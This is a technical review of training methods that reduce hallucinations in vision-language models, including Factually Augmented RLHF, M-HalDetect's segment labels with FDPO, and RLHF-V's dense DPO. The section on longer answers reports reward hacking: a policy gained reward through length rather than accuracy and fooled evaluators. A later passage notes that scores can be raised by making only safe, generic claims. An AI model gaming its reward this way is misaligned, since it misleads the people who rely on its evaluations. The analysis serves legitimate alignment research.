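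The GPT-4 judge worked from a list of object categories and an answer written by a person, without seeing the images. Sun and colleagues found that it agreed with people 94% of the time about whether answers by two models contained hallucinations. But GPT-4 reported hallucinations in 84% and 61% of those models' answers, so a judge that always reported a hallucination would have agreed with people about 70% of the time.

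Later researchers trusted the scores less. When Amirloo and colleagues reviewed a comparison of two models, they disagreed with 21 of the 96. Some entirely correct answers had lost points for including details missing from the reference, while some real hallucinations had passed. They switched to a judge that could see the image. Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4's hallucination verdicts with human ones. *Measuring the Measurers* (2024), an audit of hallucination benchmarks that included MMHal-Bench, found that tests were slightly less repeatable when an outside model judged free-form answers, and attributes this mainly to randomness in the judge. The text-only version is still in use, for example in *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026).

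### Higher scores from longer answers

Sun and colleagues first fine-tuned LLaVA again with about 120,000 additional examples based on human annotations. They then trained it on 72,000 prompts with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. The table gives results for a policy with 7 billion parameters (7B). MMBench is a multiple-choice test of visual abilities.

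| Training | Reward model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | none | 86.3 | 1.8 | 52.1 |
| Plain RLHF | 7B | 87.8 | 1.8 | 50.8 |
| Plain RLHF | 13B | 93.4 | 1.8 | 48.9 |
| Factually Augmented RLHF | 13B | 94.1 | 2.1 | 51.4 |

With the 13B reward model, plain RLHF raised the LLaVA-Bench score by seven points but did not change the MMHal-Bench score. According to Sun and colleagues, the policy had learned to raise its reward by writing longer answers instead of more accurate ones. They did not publish the answer lengths, so the size of the effect is unclear.

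*ODIN* (2024) describes text-only models that also exploit length during RLHF, and notes that a wordy, well-formatted but less helpful answer can fool both human and AI evaluators. It proposes training the reward model with two outputs, one tied to length and one kept independent of it, and discarding the length output before reinforcement learning. If GPT-4 also favors longer answers, part of the seven-point gain on LLaVA-Bench may come from wordiness.

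The flat MMHal-Bench score could also hide some improvement, because a judge that penalizes correct details missing from its reference will underrate longer answers. Still, the score provides no evidence that 10,000 comparisons focused on hallucination made the policy hallucinate less.

### Factually Augmented RLHF

Sun and colleagues responded by giving the reward model more information. In their method, Factually Augmented RLHF, the reward model receives five human-written captions of the photograph along with the image, prompt and answer. For one set of multiple-choice questions, it receives three written explanations of the correct answer instead of the captions. It uses this text both when learning from the comparisons and when scoring the policy's answers. The policy is not given the text, so the finished model does not need captions.

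Captions are most useful for checking the main contents of a picture. Five short captions of the café would probably all mention a woman at a table, so an answer that described a man on a bench would clearly conflict with them. The captions probably wouldn't give the time on the clock, and they wouldn't rule out the waiter, because captions leave out many things that are in the picture.

The method also adds rewards that do not depend on the comparisons at all. A correct answer to a yes/no or multiple-choice question earns 2 points and a wrong one earns nothing, while an unfinished answer loses 8. The adjustment for length is

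$$\text{length term} = c \times \frac{\text{tokens in the answer}}{896}$$

where 896 is the maximum length and *c* depends on the type of prompt. It is −40 for detailed descriptions, −10 for general questions and +2.5 for complex reasoning. A 200-token description loses 8.9 points and a 100-token one loses 4.5. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the difference of about 4.5 points corresponds to odds of nearly 90 to 1, more than most human preferences are likely to produce. For descriptions, then, the researchers set the pressure toward brevity by hand. For complex reasoning they slightly rewarded length, and there the trained model improved most on LLaVA-Bench, from 95.0 to 109.5, compared with gains of about four points each for conversation and description.

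The augmented version scored 94.1 on LLaVA-Bench and 2.1 on MMHal-Bench, and recovered most of the loss on MMBench. Sun and colleagues conclude that it effectively minimizes hallucinations, but their more detailed results do not support this. GPT-4 judged that the 7B model hallucinated in 67% of its MMHal-Bench answers before reinforcement learning and 68% after, while a 13B model went from 55% to 57%. Since ratings depend only on hallucination and informativeness, the higher average must have come from more informative answers. The gain is also small for a test of 96 questions. With two thirds of ratings at 2 or below and the rest at 3 or above, the standard error of the average is about 0.2 points.

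Results on POPE, a test of yes/no questions about whether an object is present, are similar. After reinforcement learning, the 7B model answered "yes" less often (41.8% of the time, down from 47.1%), but its average accuracy stayed at about 83%.

Yu and colleagues found fewer hallucinations in LLaVA-RLHF than in the original LLaVA. Human annotators found them in 65.6% of LLaVA-RLHF's MMHal-Bench answers and 70.8% of LLaVA's. On the 146 prompts used to look for every kind of error, the rates were 72.6% and 80.8%. But LLaVA-RLHF also had the extra fine-tuning data, which alone had lowered the 7B model's MMHal-Bench rate from 76% to 67% in Sun and colleagues' own tests. These comparisons therefore cannot show that the rankings helped.

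Long answers remained common after the repair. In an example published by Yu and colleagues, LLaVA-RLHF was asked what time a photograph of a kitchen was taken and wrote three paragraphs to establish that it was daytime. Sun and colleagues give an example in which they present LLaVA-RLHF's answer as more helpful. Asked where a photograph was taken, the fine-tuned model said it was at the Houston airport. LLaVA-RLHF placed it in the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport and added that a large sign gave the airport's name. The slogan quoted in the reference answer, "Welcome to Houston, Texas", names only the city.

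### A weak reward model or ambiguous labels?

Sun and colleagues attribute the failure of plain RLHF to the reward model. It had the same difficulty as the policy in matching words to images, and in early experiments it sometimes missed hallucinations in the policy's answers. They doubted that more comparisons would fix this. Yu and colleagues, who reused 2,200 of the comparisons as a baseline for their own method, argue that the problem is the labels, which have the ambiguity and poor credit assignment they attribute to overall rankings.

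Both explanations imply that the reward model will respond weakly to hallucinations. Suppose workers prefer the answer with fewer hallucinations with probability *p*, and the reward model correctly identifies that answer with probability *s*. If their errors are independent, the reward model's errors act like random label flips, and workers prefer the answer it identifies as having fewer hallucinations with probability *ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*).

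Clear labels with a weak reward model (*p* = 0.95, *s* = 0.60) give 59%, and so do ambiguous labels with a sharp reward model (*p* = 0.60, *s* = 0.95), because the formula is symmetric in *p* and *s*. In both cases the fitted bonus for looking cleaner is only about 0.36 points, and a policy can easily gain more reward in other ways, such as through length.

Captions could help to distinguish ambiguous labels from poor sight, since they improve *s* without changing *p*. Raising *s* from 0.60 to 0.80 would lift the 59% to 77% if the labels were clear, but even raising *s* to 1 would lift it only to 60% if they were ambiguous. Sun and colleagues used the same comparisons with and without captions, so a large drop in hallucinations would have been good evidence that the labels held information the reward model could not use without captions. But the hallucination rate did not drop, and they added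 the correctness and length terms together with the captions, so the higher MMHal-Bench score cannot be attributed to better sight.

The absence of a drop does not establish that the labels were at fault either. Five captions may have been too little help, or the policy may have been unable to produce more accurate answers. The 13B reward model had a larger language model and used higher-resolution images than the 7B one, yet it improved only the LLaVA-Bench score. Ambiguous labels could explain this, but so could a reward model whose visual recognition was still too weak. When Sun and colleagues used the augmented reward model to filter LLaVA's fine-tuning data, hallucination scores hardly changed, and they named the reward model's limited ability as one possible reason.

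The experiment also never varied the labels, so it could not measure the effect of clearer ones. To separate the explanations, additional workers would have to judge some of the same pairs. If the reward model failed on pairs where several workers independently agreed about which answer hallucinated less, the problem would be its ability to perceive the image. If it did well on those pairs and the workers often disagreed on the rest, the problem would be the labels.

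## M-HalDetect: annotators mark which parts are false

In *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023), who worked at the data-labeling company Scale AI, introduced a dataset called M-HalDetect. Their annotators read four descriptions of each image and marked which parts of each were false, without ranking the descriptions. Sun and colleagues' crowdworkers, by contrast, had to decide which of two answers was better, even when both were flawed.

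It covers 4,000 photographs from COCO, a widely used collection of everyday scenes. InstructBLIP, an open multimodal model of the time, wrote the 16,000 descriptions. Ten annotators, who had first passed a training course with at least 85% accuracy, divided the text into segments and gave each one of four labels:

- *Accurate*: the objects are in the image, and their descriptions and relationships are right.
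- *Inaccurate*: an object is missing from the image or wrongly described, or an interpretation is implausible.
- *Analysis*: the text interprets the scene instead of describing it.
- *Unsure*: a last resort for segments the annotator could not judge.

A segment can be as short as one word. If a description gives an object the wrong size, the annotator marks only the size as inaccurate.

### What the labels record

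Here is how an annotator might label a short description of the café photograph, in which the clock reads ten past ten and the doorway is empty:

| Segment | Label |
|---|---|
| A woman in a green coat sits at a café table. | accurate |
| The clock above the door reads | accurate |
| half past three, | inaccurate |
| and a waiter stands in the doorway. | inaccurate |
| She seems to be enjoying a quiet break. | analysis |

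Ranking this description against another would not record which parts are false. The labels also do not depend on how much weight an annotator gives to errors, the factor that decided the votes on the original pair of café descriptions.

Someone still has to choose that weight to combine the labels into a single score. With segment labels, the developer chooses it explicitly and can change it later without collecting new data.

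When annotators mark segments, it can be unclear where an error begins and ends. Gunjal and colleagues found that some annotators marked only a wrong attribute while others marked the whole phrase. In a small test, two of the researchers gave the same label to 83% of words. The annotation guidelines in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) address this by asking for the minimum number of characters that need editing or deleting. Taken literally, this rule splits the wrong time "half past three" into two errors, "half" and "three", because "past" also appears in the correct time.

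### Reward models for sentences and segments

To train a reward model, Gunjal and colleagues replaced InstructBLIP's final layer with a classifier. One version predicts a label at the last token of each sentence. A sentence counts as inaccurate if any segment in it is labeled inaccurate or unsure, so the second sentence of the café example counts as inaccurate even though its claim that there is a clock above the door is true. In Saito and colleagues' dataset, a sentence could instead be labeled "unknown" and left out of the evaluation.

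The other version predicts a label at the end of each segment. The researchers trained both with two classes, which merge analysis into accurate, and with three classes, which keep them separate. The table shows how often each model's prediction matched the label on descriptions of images held back from training:

| Unit | Two classes | Three classes |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 79.2% | 71.4% |
| Segment | 83.9% | 77.2% |

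The segment models had an advantage because Gunjal and colleagues gave them the annotators' segment boundaries. On new text, a model would have to find the boundaries itself. They did not train a model to do this, so they used only the sentence models to choose between responses.

They scored a whole description by averaging the log-probability that each sentence contained no hallucination. They then sampled up to 64 descriptions of an image and kept the one with the highest score. They used this procedure, called best-of-*n* selection, in place of reinforcement learning, so the experiment does not show whether a policy trained against this reward model would learn to exploit it.

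### Why two classes were too few

The two-class model looks better in the table, but it over-rewarded subjective analysis. A sentence such as "She seems to be enjoying a quiet break" is hard to prove wrong, so a model that has learned to treat analysis as accurate will give it a high score. If a description has three factual sentences, each with a 70% chance of being free of hallucinations, its average log-probability is −0.36. Two added sentences of analysis, at 98% each, raise the average to −0.22, although they add no information about the picture.

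Three-class accuracy is lower partly because the task is harder. When Gunjal and colleagues merged the three-class model's predictions into two classes, that model did about as well as the one trained on two classes. They used the three-class model for selection.

Merging analysis with inaccurate text caused a different problem. In a separate experiment, a policy trained to avoid analysis hallucinated more than one whose training ignored analysis. The researchers suspect this happened because InstructBLIP often ends a description with a sentence of analysis, so a policy that learns to avoid analysis may keep writing after it has run out of accurate things to describe. Merging analysis with either accurate or inaccurate text builds a judgment about the value of interpretation into the labels, and a developer who stores only the merged labels cannot undo it.

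### Fine-grained DPO

The experiment on analysis used fine-grained direct preference optimization (FDPO), which trains the policy on the labeled segments directly, without a reward model or preference pairs. For a segment *y*, let *x* be the prompt and everything the description says before that segment. FDPO compares the segment's probability under the policy with its probability under the starting model:

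$$r = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid I,x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{FDPO}} = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(\beta r) & \text{if } y \text{ is accurate} \\ -\log \sigma(-\beta r) & \text{if } y \text{ is inaccurate} \end{cases}$$

Training minimizes the average of this loss over all accurate and inaccurate segments, skipping any class the developer wants to ignore. At the start, *r* is zero and every segment has a loss of 0.69. With β at 0.5, the value Gunjal and colleagues used, doubling the probability of an accurate segment or halving that of an inaccurate one lowers the segment's loss to 0.53. The training signal weakens as the policy moves further in the right direction.

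Without a second response to cancel DPO's rescaling factor *Z*, FDPO simply omits it and treats the starting model's probability as the neutral point.

For the café description, training makes "half past three" less likely after "The clock above the door reads" and makes the accurate opening more likely. DPO on whole responses would have made both more likely or both less likely.

### Fewer hallucinations, on a small test

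Human annotators labeled new descriptions of 50 other COCO images in the same way. The hallucination rate here is the share of words marked inaccurate, leaving out analysis:

| Model | Method | Hallucination rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | none | 29% | |
| InstructBLIP | FDPO, analysis ignored | 17% | 41% |
| InstructBLIP | FDPO, analysis treated as inaccurate | 30% | none |
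| InstructBLIP | best of 16 | 18% | 38% |
| InstructBLIP | best of 64 | 13% | 55% |
| LLaVA | none | 19.5% | |
| LLaVA | best of 16 | 16.6% | 15% |
| mPLUG-OWL | none | 52.4% | |
| mPLUG-OWL | best of 16 | 29.3% | 44% |

The FDPO figures were measured at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most likely next token. At a temperature of 1, the rate was 25% when analysis was ignored and 42% when it was treated as inaccurate. Selection gave the lowest rate but requires generating 64 descriptions for every one shown to a user, while FDPO adds no computation after training.

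The reward model's training data included no text from LLaVA or from mPLUG-OWL, another open model. The improvement for mPLUG-OWL is therefore good evidence that the labels capture more than patterns specific to InstructBLIP. The paper's abstract puts this improvement at 57%, but the measured rates imply 44%. LLaVA improved by only three percentage points, which could be chance with 50 images.

These results show that segment labels can reduce hallucinations, but not that they work better than rankings, because Gunjal and colleagues did not collect rankings of the same descriptions. More labels of the same kind might not have helped much, since a reward model trained on a quarter of the data was only about one percentage point less accurate than one trained on all of it.

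### What marking errors leaves out

Like a ranking, a label of "inaccurate" does not show what should replace the error. Suppose the policy gives "half past three" a probability of 40%, "ten to two" 30% and the correct "ten past ten" 5%. If training cuts the first to 10% and the other options grow in proportion, the correct time rises only to 7.5%, while "ten to two", which is also incorrect, rises to 45%. RLHF-V's annotators supplied the replacements by writing corrections.

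Another weakness is that unmarked text counts as accurate. Gunjal and colleagues let annotators skip a few words when a sentence had too many segments, and the skipped words were often punctuation or openings such as "The image features". But FDPO would reinforce any error among them. If a quarter of the text is false and annotators miss a tenth of that quarter, about 3% of the text labeled accurate is false. This share is small, but the missed errors may be the hardest to see, and so the ones the model most needs to learn about.

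The labels also don't measure coverage. "A woman sits at a café table" is entirely accurate but omits nearly everything in the image. Gunjal and colleagues measured errors as a share of words so that a model could not improve its result just by writing less, but it can still do so by making only safe claims. They noticed that descriptions became slightly more generic after training, and suggested adding separate reward models for informativeness.

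Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Saying Less*, built coverage into the reward itself. They listed 160 kinds of object and recorded whether each was present or absent in 5,000 COCO images, using an AI rater whose answers they checked by sampling. During reinforcement learning, a program splits each description into parts of sentences and looks up the objects named in each part:

- A part that names any absent object gets −1.
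- A part that names no listed object gets −0.1.
- A part with no absent objects gets +1 if it names a present object for the first time, and 0 if it only repeats earlier ones.

After training, Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters, mentioned 69.6% of the objects present, up from 50.5%. The share of its object mentions that were hallucinated fell from 11.8% to 9.4%. When the researchers instead used the same object records to penalize the hallucination rate of whole responses, that rate fell to 4%, but coverage of present objects collapsed. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) also found that whole-caption scores often reduce hallucination by increasing omissions.

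However, the lookup checks only objects. If "clock" is on the list, "the clock reads half past three" earns the full reward for mentioning a clock, even if the time is wrong. M-HalDetect's annotators would mark the wrong time as false.

### Segment rewards in newer training methods

*Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (2026) still used M-HalDetect to evaluate a small reward model that scores parts of a response. Other researchers have replaced the human labels. *FGAIF* (2024) had an AI model label parts of sentences, and trained separate reward models for errors about objects, attributes and relations. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) leaves the main model unchanged and uses a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters to guide the main model's choice of each token.

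A reward model can also learn sentence scores from rankings of whole responses. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) does this for text by scoring each sentence and learning how to combine the scores to predict the preference. The model outperformed a response-level model by 2.7% on RewardBench, a test of reward models. Its sentence scores are still only estimates of what led to the preference, since no annotator judged the sentences.

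Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SD-GRPO*, changed the reinforcement learning algorithm. They started from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes several responses to a prompt and the algorithm compares each one's reward with the group average. Response *g*, with reward *r<sub>g</sub>*, gets the advantage

$$\hat{A}_g = \frac{r_g - \mu}{\sigma_r}$$

where μ and σ<sub>r</sub> are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the response gets the same advantage, which determines how strongly training makes it more or less likely. SD-GRPO does the calculation separately for each segment *s*:

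$$\hat{A}_{g,s} = \frac{r_{g,s} - \mu_s}{\sigma_s}$$

For example, two responses might each describe the same two photographs. The first gets photograph 1 right (reward 1) and photograph 2 wrong (reward 0), and the second does the reverse. Both average 0.5, so GRPO gives every token an advantage of zero and the policy learns nothing. SD-GRPO gives each correct segment an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1.

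Kim and colleagues prove that the average squared difference between the two kinds of advantage is 2(1 − κ), where κ is the correlation between them. If a response has *S* unrelated segments whose rewards vary equally, and its overall reward is the average of those rewards, then κ is 1/√*S*. The average squared difference is then 0.85 for three segments and 1.24 for seven, compared with an average squared advantage of 1. A shared reward therefore works less well for longer responses.

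On images made of several photographs side by side, SD-GRPO improved the descriptions' similarity to human-written ones by 1.3 to 1.5 points with three photographs and 2.5 to 2.8 with seven. On questions about charts, it raised accuracy by 1.0 to 3.2 points when the model reasoned before answering, but lowered it in four of six comparisons when the model gave short direct answers. The method needs responses that divide naturally into segments, each with its own reference answer. Similarity to a reference is also an imperfect check on whether a caption is true, since a caption with one wrong number can still closely resemble the correct one.

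### How fine should the segments be?

Finer segments do not always help. Han, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Visual Representation and Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model on visual mathematics problems and gave more of the reward to the parts of its answer most closely linked to important regions of the image. Average accuracy on two tests depended on the size of those parts:

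| Unit | MathVerse | MathVision | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response (plain GRPO) | 45.9% | 28.3% | 37.1% |
| Paragraph | 47.6% | 29.3% | 38.4% |
| Sentence | 47.1% | 26.6% | 36.9% |
| Token | 46.2% | 26.6% | 36.4% |

Han and colleagues argue that very small segments break up coherent steps of reasoning and make credit assignment noisy and unstable. The evidence is limited because sentence and token weights did worse than plain GRPO on only one of the two tests. The answers also had no error labels. The weights came from the model's internal links between words and image regions, and they only strengthened or weakened a reward based on the final answer, so a correct sentence in a wrong solution still received a penalty.

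Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation*, reports more stable training with token-level credit. For each token, the method compares the token's dependence on the image and the model's uncertainty about the token with the patterns in correct answers. Token-level credit can therefore work in visual reasoning, but the result depends on how it is estimated.

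For text, *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) gives examples in which a token-level reward model gave very different scores to pieces of the same word and still rewarded a sentence on its second repetition. A segment-level model gave the repeated sentences consistently low scores.

Long and colleagues ran the most relevant test for image descriptions, because they varied the unit of text they rewarded while using the same records of which objects were present. Rewarding individual object mentions made training unstable, and coverage and hallucination both rose. Rewarding parts of sentences increased coverage and kept hallucination under control. This suggests that a segment should be long enough to contain a checkable claim, such as "A waiter stands in the doorway" rather than "stands" alone.

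Some qualities of a response don't belong to any single segment. Kim and colleagues found this when captioning scientific figures, whose panels share a context. An equal blend of segment and whole-response advantages produced better captions than either alone. With GPT-4o as the judge, comparing captions with human-written references, the blend beat pure segment rewards by 11 and 18 percentage points for the two model sizes tested.

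## RLHF-V: annotators correct the errors

The annotators for RLHF-V rewrote the false parts of each response, so the data records both the errors and what the image shows. Yu and colleagues released the study in December 2023 and presented it at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2024. They collected responses to about 1,400 prompts from Muffin, an open model that several of them had helped build on a 13-billion-parameter language model. Some prompts came from an existing instruction dataset, and GPT-4 wrote the others, which ask for detailed descriptions.

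Corrected responses averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments, for a total of about 3,700 corrections. Most concerned objects, positions or counts.

### Pairs with a clear winner

The original response and its corrected version form a preference pair, with the corrected version preferred. For one of the clock-tower descriptions from Yu and colleagues, the corrected version gives the right time, puts the flags in the right corner, and replaces the invented people with trees. The other description is paired with its own corrected version, so annotators don't have to decide which of the two flawed originals is better.

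This removes the disagreement over weights that split the votes on the café photograph. Replacing a false claim with a true one raises a description's value by 1 + *w*, and deleting a false claim raises it by *w*. Description A was worth 8 − 2*w* with its two errors, and is worth 10 once someone corrects the clock and writes that the doorway is empty. Annotators with weights of 1 and 20 would both prefer the corrected version.

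Most of the wording stays the same, so the pairs also contain little shallow bias or linguistic variance, two of the three parts into which Yu and colleagues divide a preference. Length could still indicate which response was corrected if annotators tend to delete more than they add. The paper gives the average length only after correction, so the size of any such bias is unknown.

An error that the annotator misses appears in both versions, so its effects on the DPO loss largely cancel, whereas FDPO would reinforce it.

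Because the corrected version is always the preferred one, the pairs cannot show how many true claims would make up for an error. A developer who wants fuller descriptions and can tolerate a few mistakes would need other data to teach the model that preference.

### Dense DPO on one sentence

Ordinary DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all tokens with equal weight. Yu and colleagues wanted the corrected words to count for more, so they replaced the sum with a weighted average and called the method dense direct preference optimization (dense DPO):

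$$\log \pi(y \mid I,x) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i \mid I,x,y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i \mid I,x,y_{<i})\right]$$

$$N = |y_u| + \gamma\,|y_c|$$

Here *y<sub>u</sub>* is the set of unchanged tokens, *y<sub>c</sub>* is the set of corrected ones, and *y*<sub><*i*</sub> is everything before token *i*. Yu and colleagues set the weight γ to 5. Dividing by *N* keeps longer responses from getting larger totals. The weighted average replaces the ordinary log-probability in the DPO loss, for both the policy and the starting model.

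Suppose Muffin generates "A clock reading half past three hangs above the door" and the annotator changes the time to "ten past ten". If each word is one token, seven are unchanged and three corrected, so *N* is 7 + 5 × 3 = 22.

| Part of the sentence | Words | Weight in ordinary DPO | Weight in dense DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A clock reading" | 3 | 30% | 14% |
| the time | 3 | 30% | 68% |
| "hangs above the door" | 4 | 40% | 18% |

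The opening has no effect under either method. Its words follow the same image and prompt in both versions, so their probabilities are the same and cancel when the loss subtracts one version from the other. The probabilities of the last four words do not cancel exactly, because they depend on the time that comes before those words.

Suppose training has tripled the probability of "ten past ten" and cut the probability of "half past three" to a third. By accident, it has also made "hangs above the door" 20% less likely after the correct time and 25% more likely after the wrong one. The change to the time contributes 2.20 to the difference between the two versions, and the last four words contribute −0.45. These words offset 20% of the progress on the time in ordinary DPO and 4% in dense DPO.

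Dense DPO also produces a smaller overall difference, 0.48 compared with 1.75, because it divides by *N*. With β at 0.5, the value Yu and colleagues used, the pair's loss falls from 0.69 at the start to 0.58 under dense DPO and 0.35 under ordinary DPO. A pair therefore continues to influence training for longer under dense DPO.

Dividing by *N* has a side effect when a correction changes the length. If "10:10" were a single token, *N* would be 12 for the corrected version and 22 for the original, and the opening's contributions to the two scores would no longer cancel. Training would then make "A clock reading" slightly more likely. A correction longer than the error would make that opening slightly less likely, even though it is accurate.

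Dense DPO needs a person to show which words matter. Some later methods choose them automatically, by how strongly the model's prediction of each word depends on the image. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) object in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* that this favors details the model already recognizes well and neglects those it cannot yet recognize. Their method gives extra weight to words for which the model favors a prediction based on a blurred copy of the image. Human corrections avoid the problem because annotators choose what to correct from what they see in the image themselves.

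### What the 34.8% measures

Before using the corrections, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a large dataset of short questions about images with human answers. They reasoned that much of the usual training text, which GPT models wrote from text annotations without seeing the images, contains hallucinations. The project's code repository, *Towards Trustworthy MLLMs via Behavior Alignment from Fine-grained Correctional Human Feedback* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), starts dense DPO from this fine-tuned model.

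Human annotators then looked for errors in responses to 146 prompts. The table gives the share of responses with at least one error of each kind:

| Model | Objects | Positions | Counts | Any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 33.6% | 16.4% | 26.0% | 74.7% |
| Muffin fine-tuned on VQAv2 | 34.3% | 17.1% | 17.1% | 65.1% |
| … then ordinary DPO on the corrections | 21.9% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 57.5% |
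| … then dense DPO on the corrections | 21.9% | 7.5% | 14.4% | 55.5% |

According to the paper's abstract, RLHF-V reduced the hallucination rate by 34.8%. This figure is the relative fall in object hallucinations, from 33.6% to 21.9%. The share of responses with any hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a relative fall of 26%. Fine-tuning on VQAv2, without any corrections, produced half of that fall.

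For objects, however, the whole improvement came from the corrections. After fine-tuning on VQAv2, 50 of the 146 responses contained an object hallucination, one more than before. Training on the corrections then cut the number to 32, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance.

The new loss, dense DPO, added little. After training on the same corrections, 84 responses still had an error with ordinary DPO and 81 with dense DPO. The two tied on objects, dense DPO did better on positions, and ordinary DPO did better on counts. With so few prompts, a difference of three responses does not establish that dense DPO is better. Most of the improvement clearly came from the data.

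On Object HalBench, the response-level hallucination rate fell from 50.5% to 12.2%, slightly below GPT-4V's. But GPT-4V mentioned 2.1 times as many objects per response, so it had more chances to hallucinate. When asked for a thorough description of a kitchen, RLHF-V wrote three sentences. GPT-4V wrote about six times as much and covered the countertop, floor tiles and lighting, but it also mentioned an exhaust hood that wasn't there.

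Other evidence on helpfulness is mixed. Compared with Muffin, RLHF-V scored higher on LLaVA-Bench for conversation (93.1, up from 89.3) but lower for detailed description (75.3, down from 79.7) and complex reasoning (91.6, down from 97.7). Its answers on MMHal-Bench were more informative. Yu and colleagues did not measure coverage directly.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether models invent objects that would suit the scene, such as a person on an empty street. For ten common objects in each of four kinds of scene, they compared the hallucination rate within the scene with the rate across all images. The rate was 1.7 percentage points higher within the scene for RLHF-V, 5.0 for GPT-4V and 9.2 for LLaVA-1.5. They conclude that corrections teach a model the limits of reasonable generalization. But the relative increase was almost the same for RLHF-V (43%) as for LLaVA-1.5 (42%). RLHF-V hallucinated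 these objects much less often overall, which is enough to explain its smaller absolute gap.

### 200 corrections against 2,200 rankings

To compare corrections with rankings, Yu and colleagues trained the same model on 2,200 of the rankings that crowdworkers had made for LLaVA-RLHF. Both kinds of data reduced hallucinations, but with 200 corrected responses the model reached about the same hallucination rate as with all 2,200 rankings. It kept improving as they added corrections, up to the full 1,400. They plotted these results without giving exact rates.

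They attribute the advantage to clearer labels and to more direct feedback on the hallucinated segments. Several other things differed between the two datasets:

| | RLHF-V corrections | LLaVA-RLHF rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the responses | Muffin | a version of LLaVA |
| Prompts | detailed descriptions and questions | last turn of a conversation about a photograph |
| Annotators | a group supervised by the researchers | crowdworkers |
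| Preferred response | errors corrected | may still contain errors |
| Rejected response | same wording apart from the errors | a separate answer |

The source of the responses may matter a great deal, because the corrections cover Muffin's mistakes and the rankings cover LLaVA's. One experiment by Yu and colleagues gives an idea of the effect of such a mismatch. When they trained LLaVA on the corrections of Muffin's responses, its hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms, compared with 15% for the VQAv2-tuned Muffin. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in other ways. The researchers later had annotators correct 1,065 of LLaVA's own responses, and then released about 5,700 corrections covering several models.

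The test prompts also favored the corrections, because a third of the 146 are requests for a detailed description, as are many of the correction prompts. The loss may have differed too, because rankings do not identify corrected words for dense DPO to emphasize.

Comparing 200 items with 2,200 may also understate the work that corrections take. At 2.65 corrections per response, annotators made about 530 corrections across the 200 responses, and each meant finding an error and writing a replacement, whereas a ranking requires one choice. Yu and colleagues did not report how long either task took.

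Even if the responses, prompts and annotators had been the same, the comparison would not isolate annotation ambiguity. A model can learn slowly even from a clear ranking, because the two answers differ in dozens of ways and the label does not identify the one that mattered. A ranking also cannot supply a correct time that neither answer contains. To separate these causes, researchers could have several people rank pairs of Muffin's own responses, then train one model on the pairs where everyone agreed and another on the pairs where they split. The gap between these two models would measure the harm from ambiguity. Any remaining gap between the model trained on unanimous rankings and one trained on corrections would have another cause.

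### Are corrections too unlike the model's own text?

On-policy data are responses sampled from the model being trained. A corrected response is on-policy except for the words the annotator wrote, which the model was often unlikely to produce. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that DPO learns very little from such text.

Part of Yang and colleagues' argument follows from the exact solution of the RLHF objective, which rescales the starting model's probabilities. A response whose probability starts close to zero usually stays close to zero. They also claim that the policy can never learn such a response, but that is true only if the probability is exactly zero, and a language model gives every token some probability.

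The other part concerns DPO's training signal, which weakens for a pair as the preferred answer's probability rises relative to its starting value, even if that probability is still tiny. Suppose the starting model gives the wrong time, "half past three", a probability of 40% and the right time, "ten past ten", 0.01%. Training then halves the first and multiplies the second by 100. With β at 0.5, the signal from this pair is now 87% weaker, but the model still gives the wrong answer 20% of the time and the right one only 1% of the time. With β at 0.1, the value Yang and colleagues used, the signal is 26% weaker, so the size of the problem depends heavily on this setting.

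Their remedy, on-policy alignment (OPA), changes the model before preference training starts. The model writes responses, and GPT-4V corrects them with as few changes as possible. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the corrected responses and reference answers, so that it becomes likely to produce the corrected text. The full method, OPA-DPO, then runs a form of DPO starting from this fine-tuned model.

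They tested the idea on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 with 4,800 training examples. The table shows results on AMBER, a benchmark of 1,004 images with detailed object labels. "Hallucination" is the share of responses with a hallucination and "coverage" the share of labeled objects that the responses mention:

| Training | Hallucination, 7B | Coverage, 7B | Hallucination, 13B | Coverage, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
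| None | 34.7% | 51.6% | 31.8% | 51.9% |
| Preference training only | 22.6% | 48.0% | 27.5% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning on corrections only | 23.2% | 52.8% | 21.4% | 54.1% |
| Both (OPA-DPO) | 11.6% | 47.9% | 12.8% | 48.3% |

Adding the fine-tuning step roughly halved the hallucination rate compared with preference training alone. Yang and colleagues also looked at 200 heavily corrected responses and found that preference training alone hardly changed how likely the model was to produce them, while OPA-DPO made them much more likely. Both results support their claim that corrected text is hard for DPO to learn.

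But preference training alone cut the 7B model's hallucination rate by a third, probably mainly by making the false text less likely, which does not require learning the corrections. This matches RLHF-V's results, where ordinary DPO on human corrections substantially reduced object hallucinations. The fine-tuning step also gives the model a second round of training on the same examples, plus the reference answers, so being on-policy may not be the only reason it helps.

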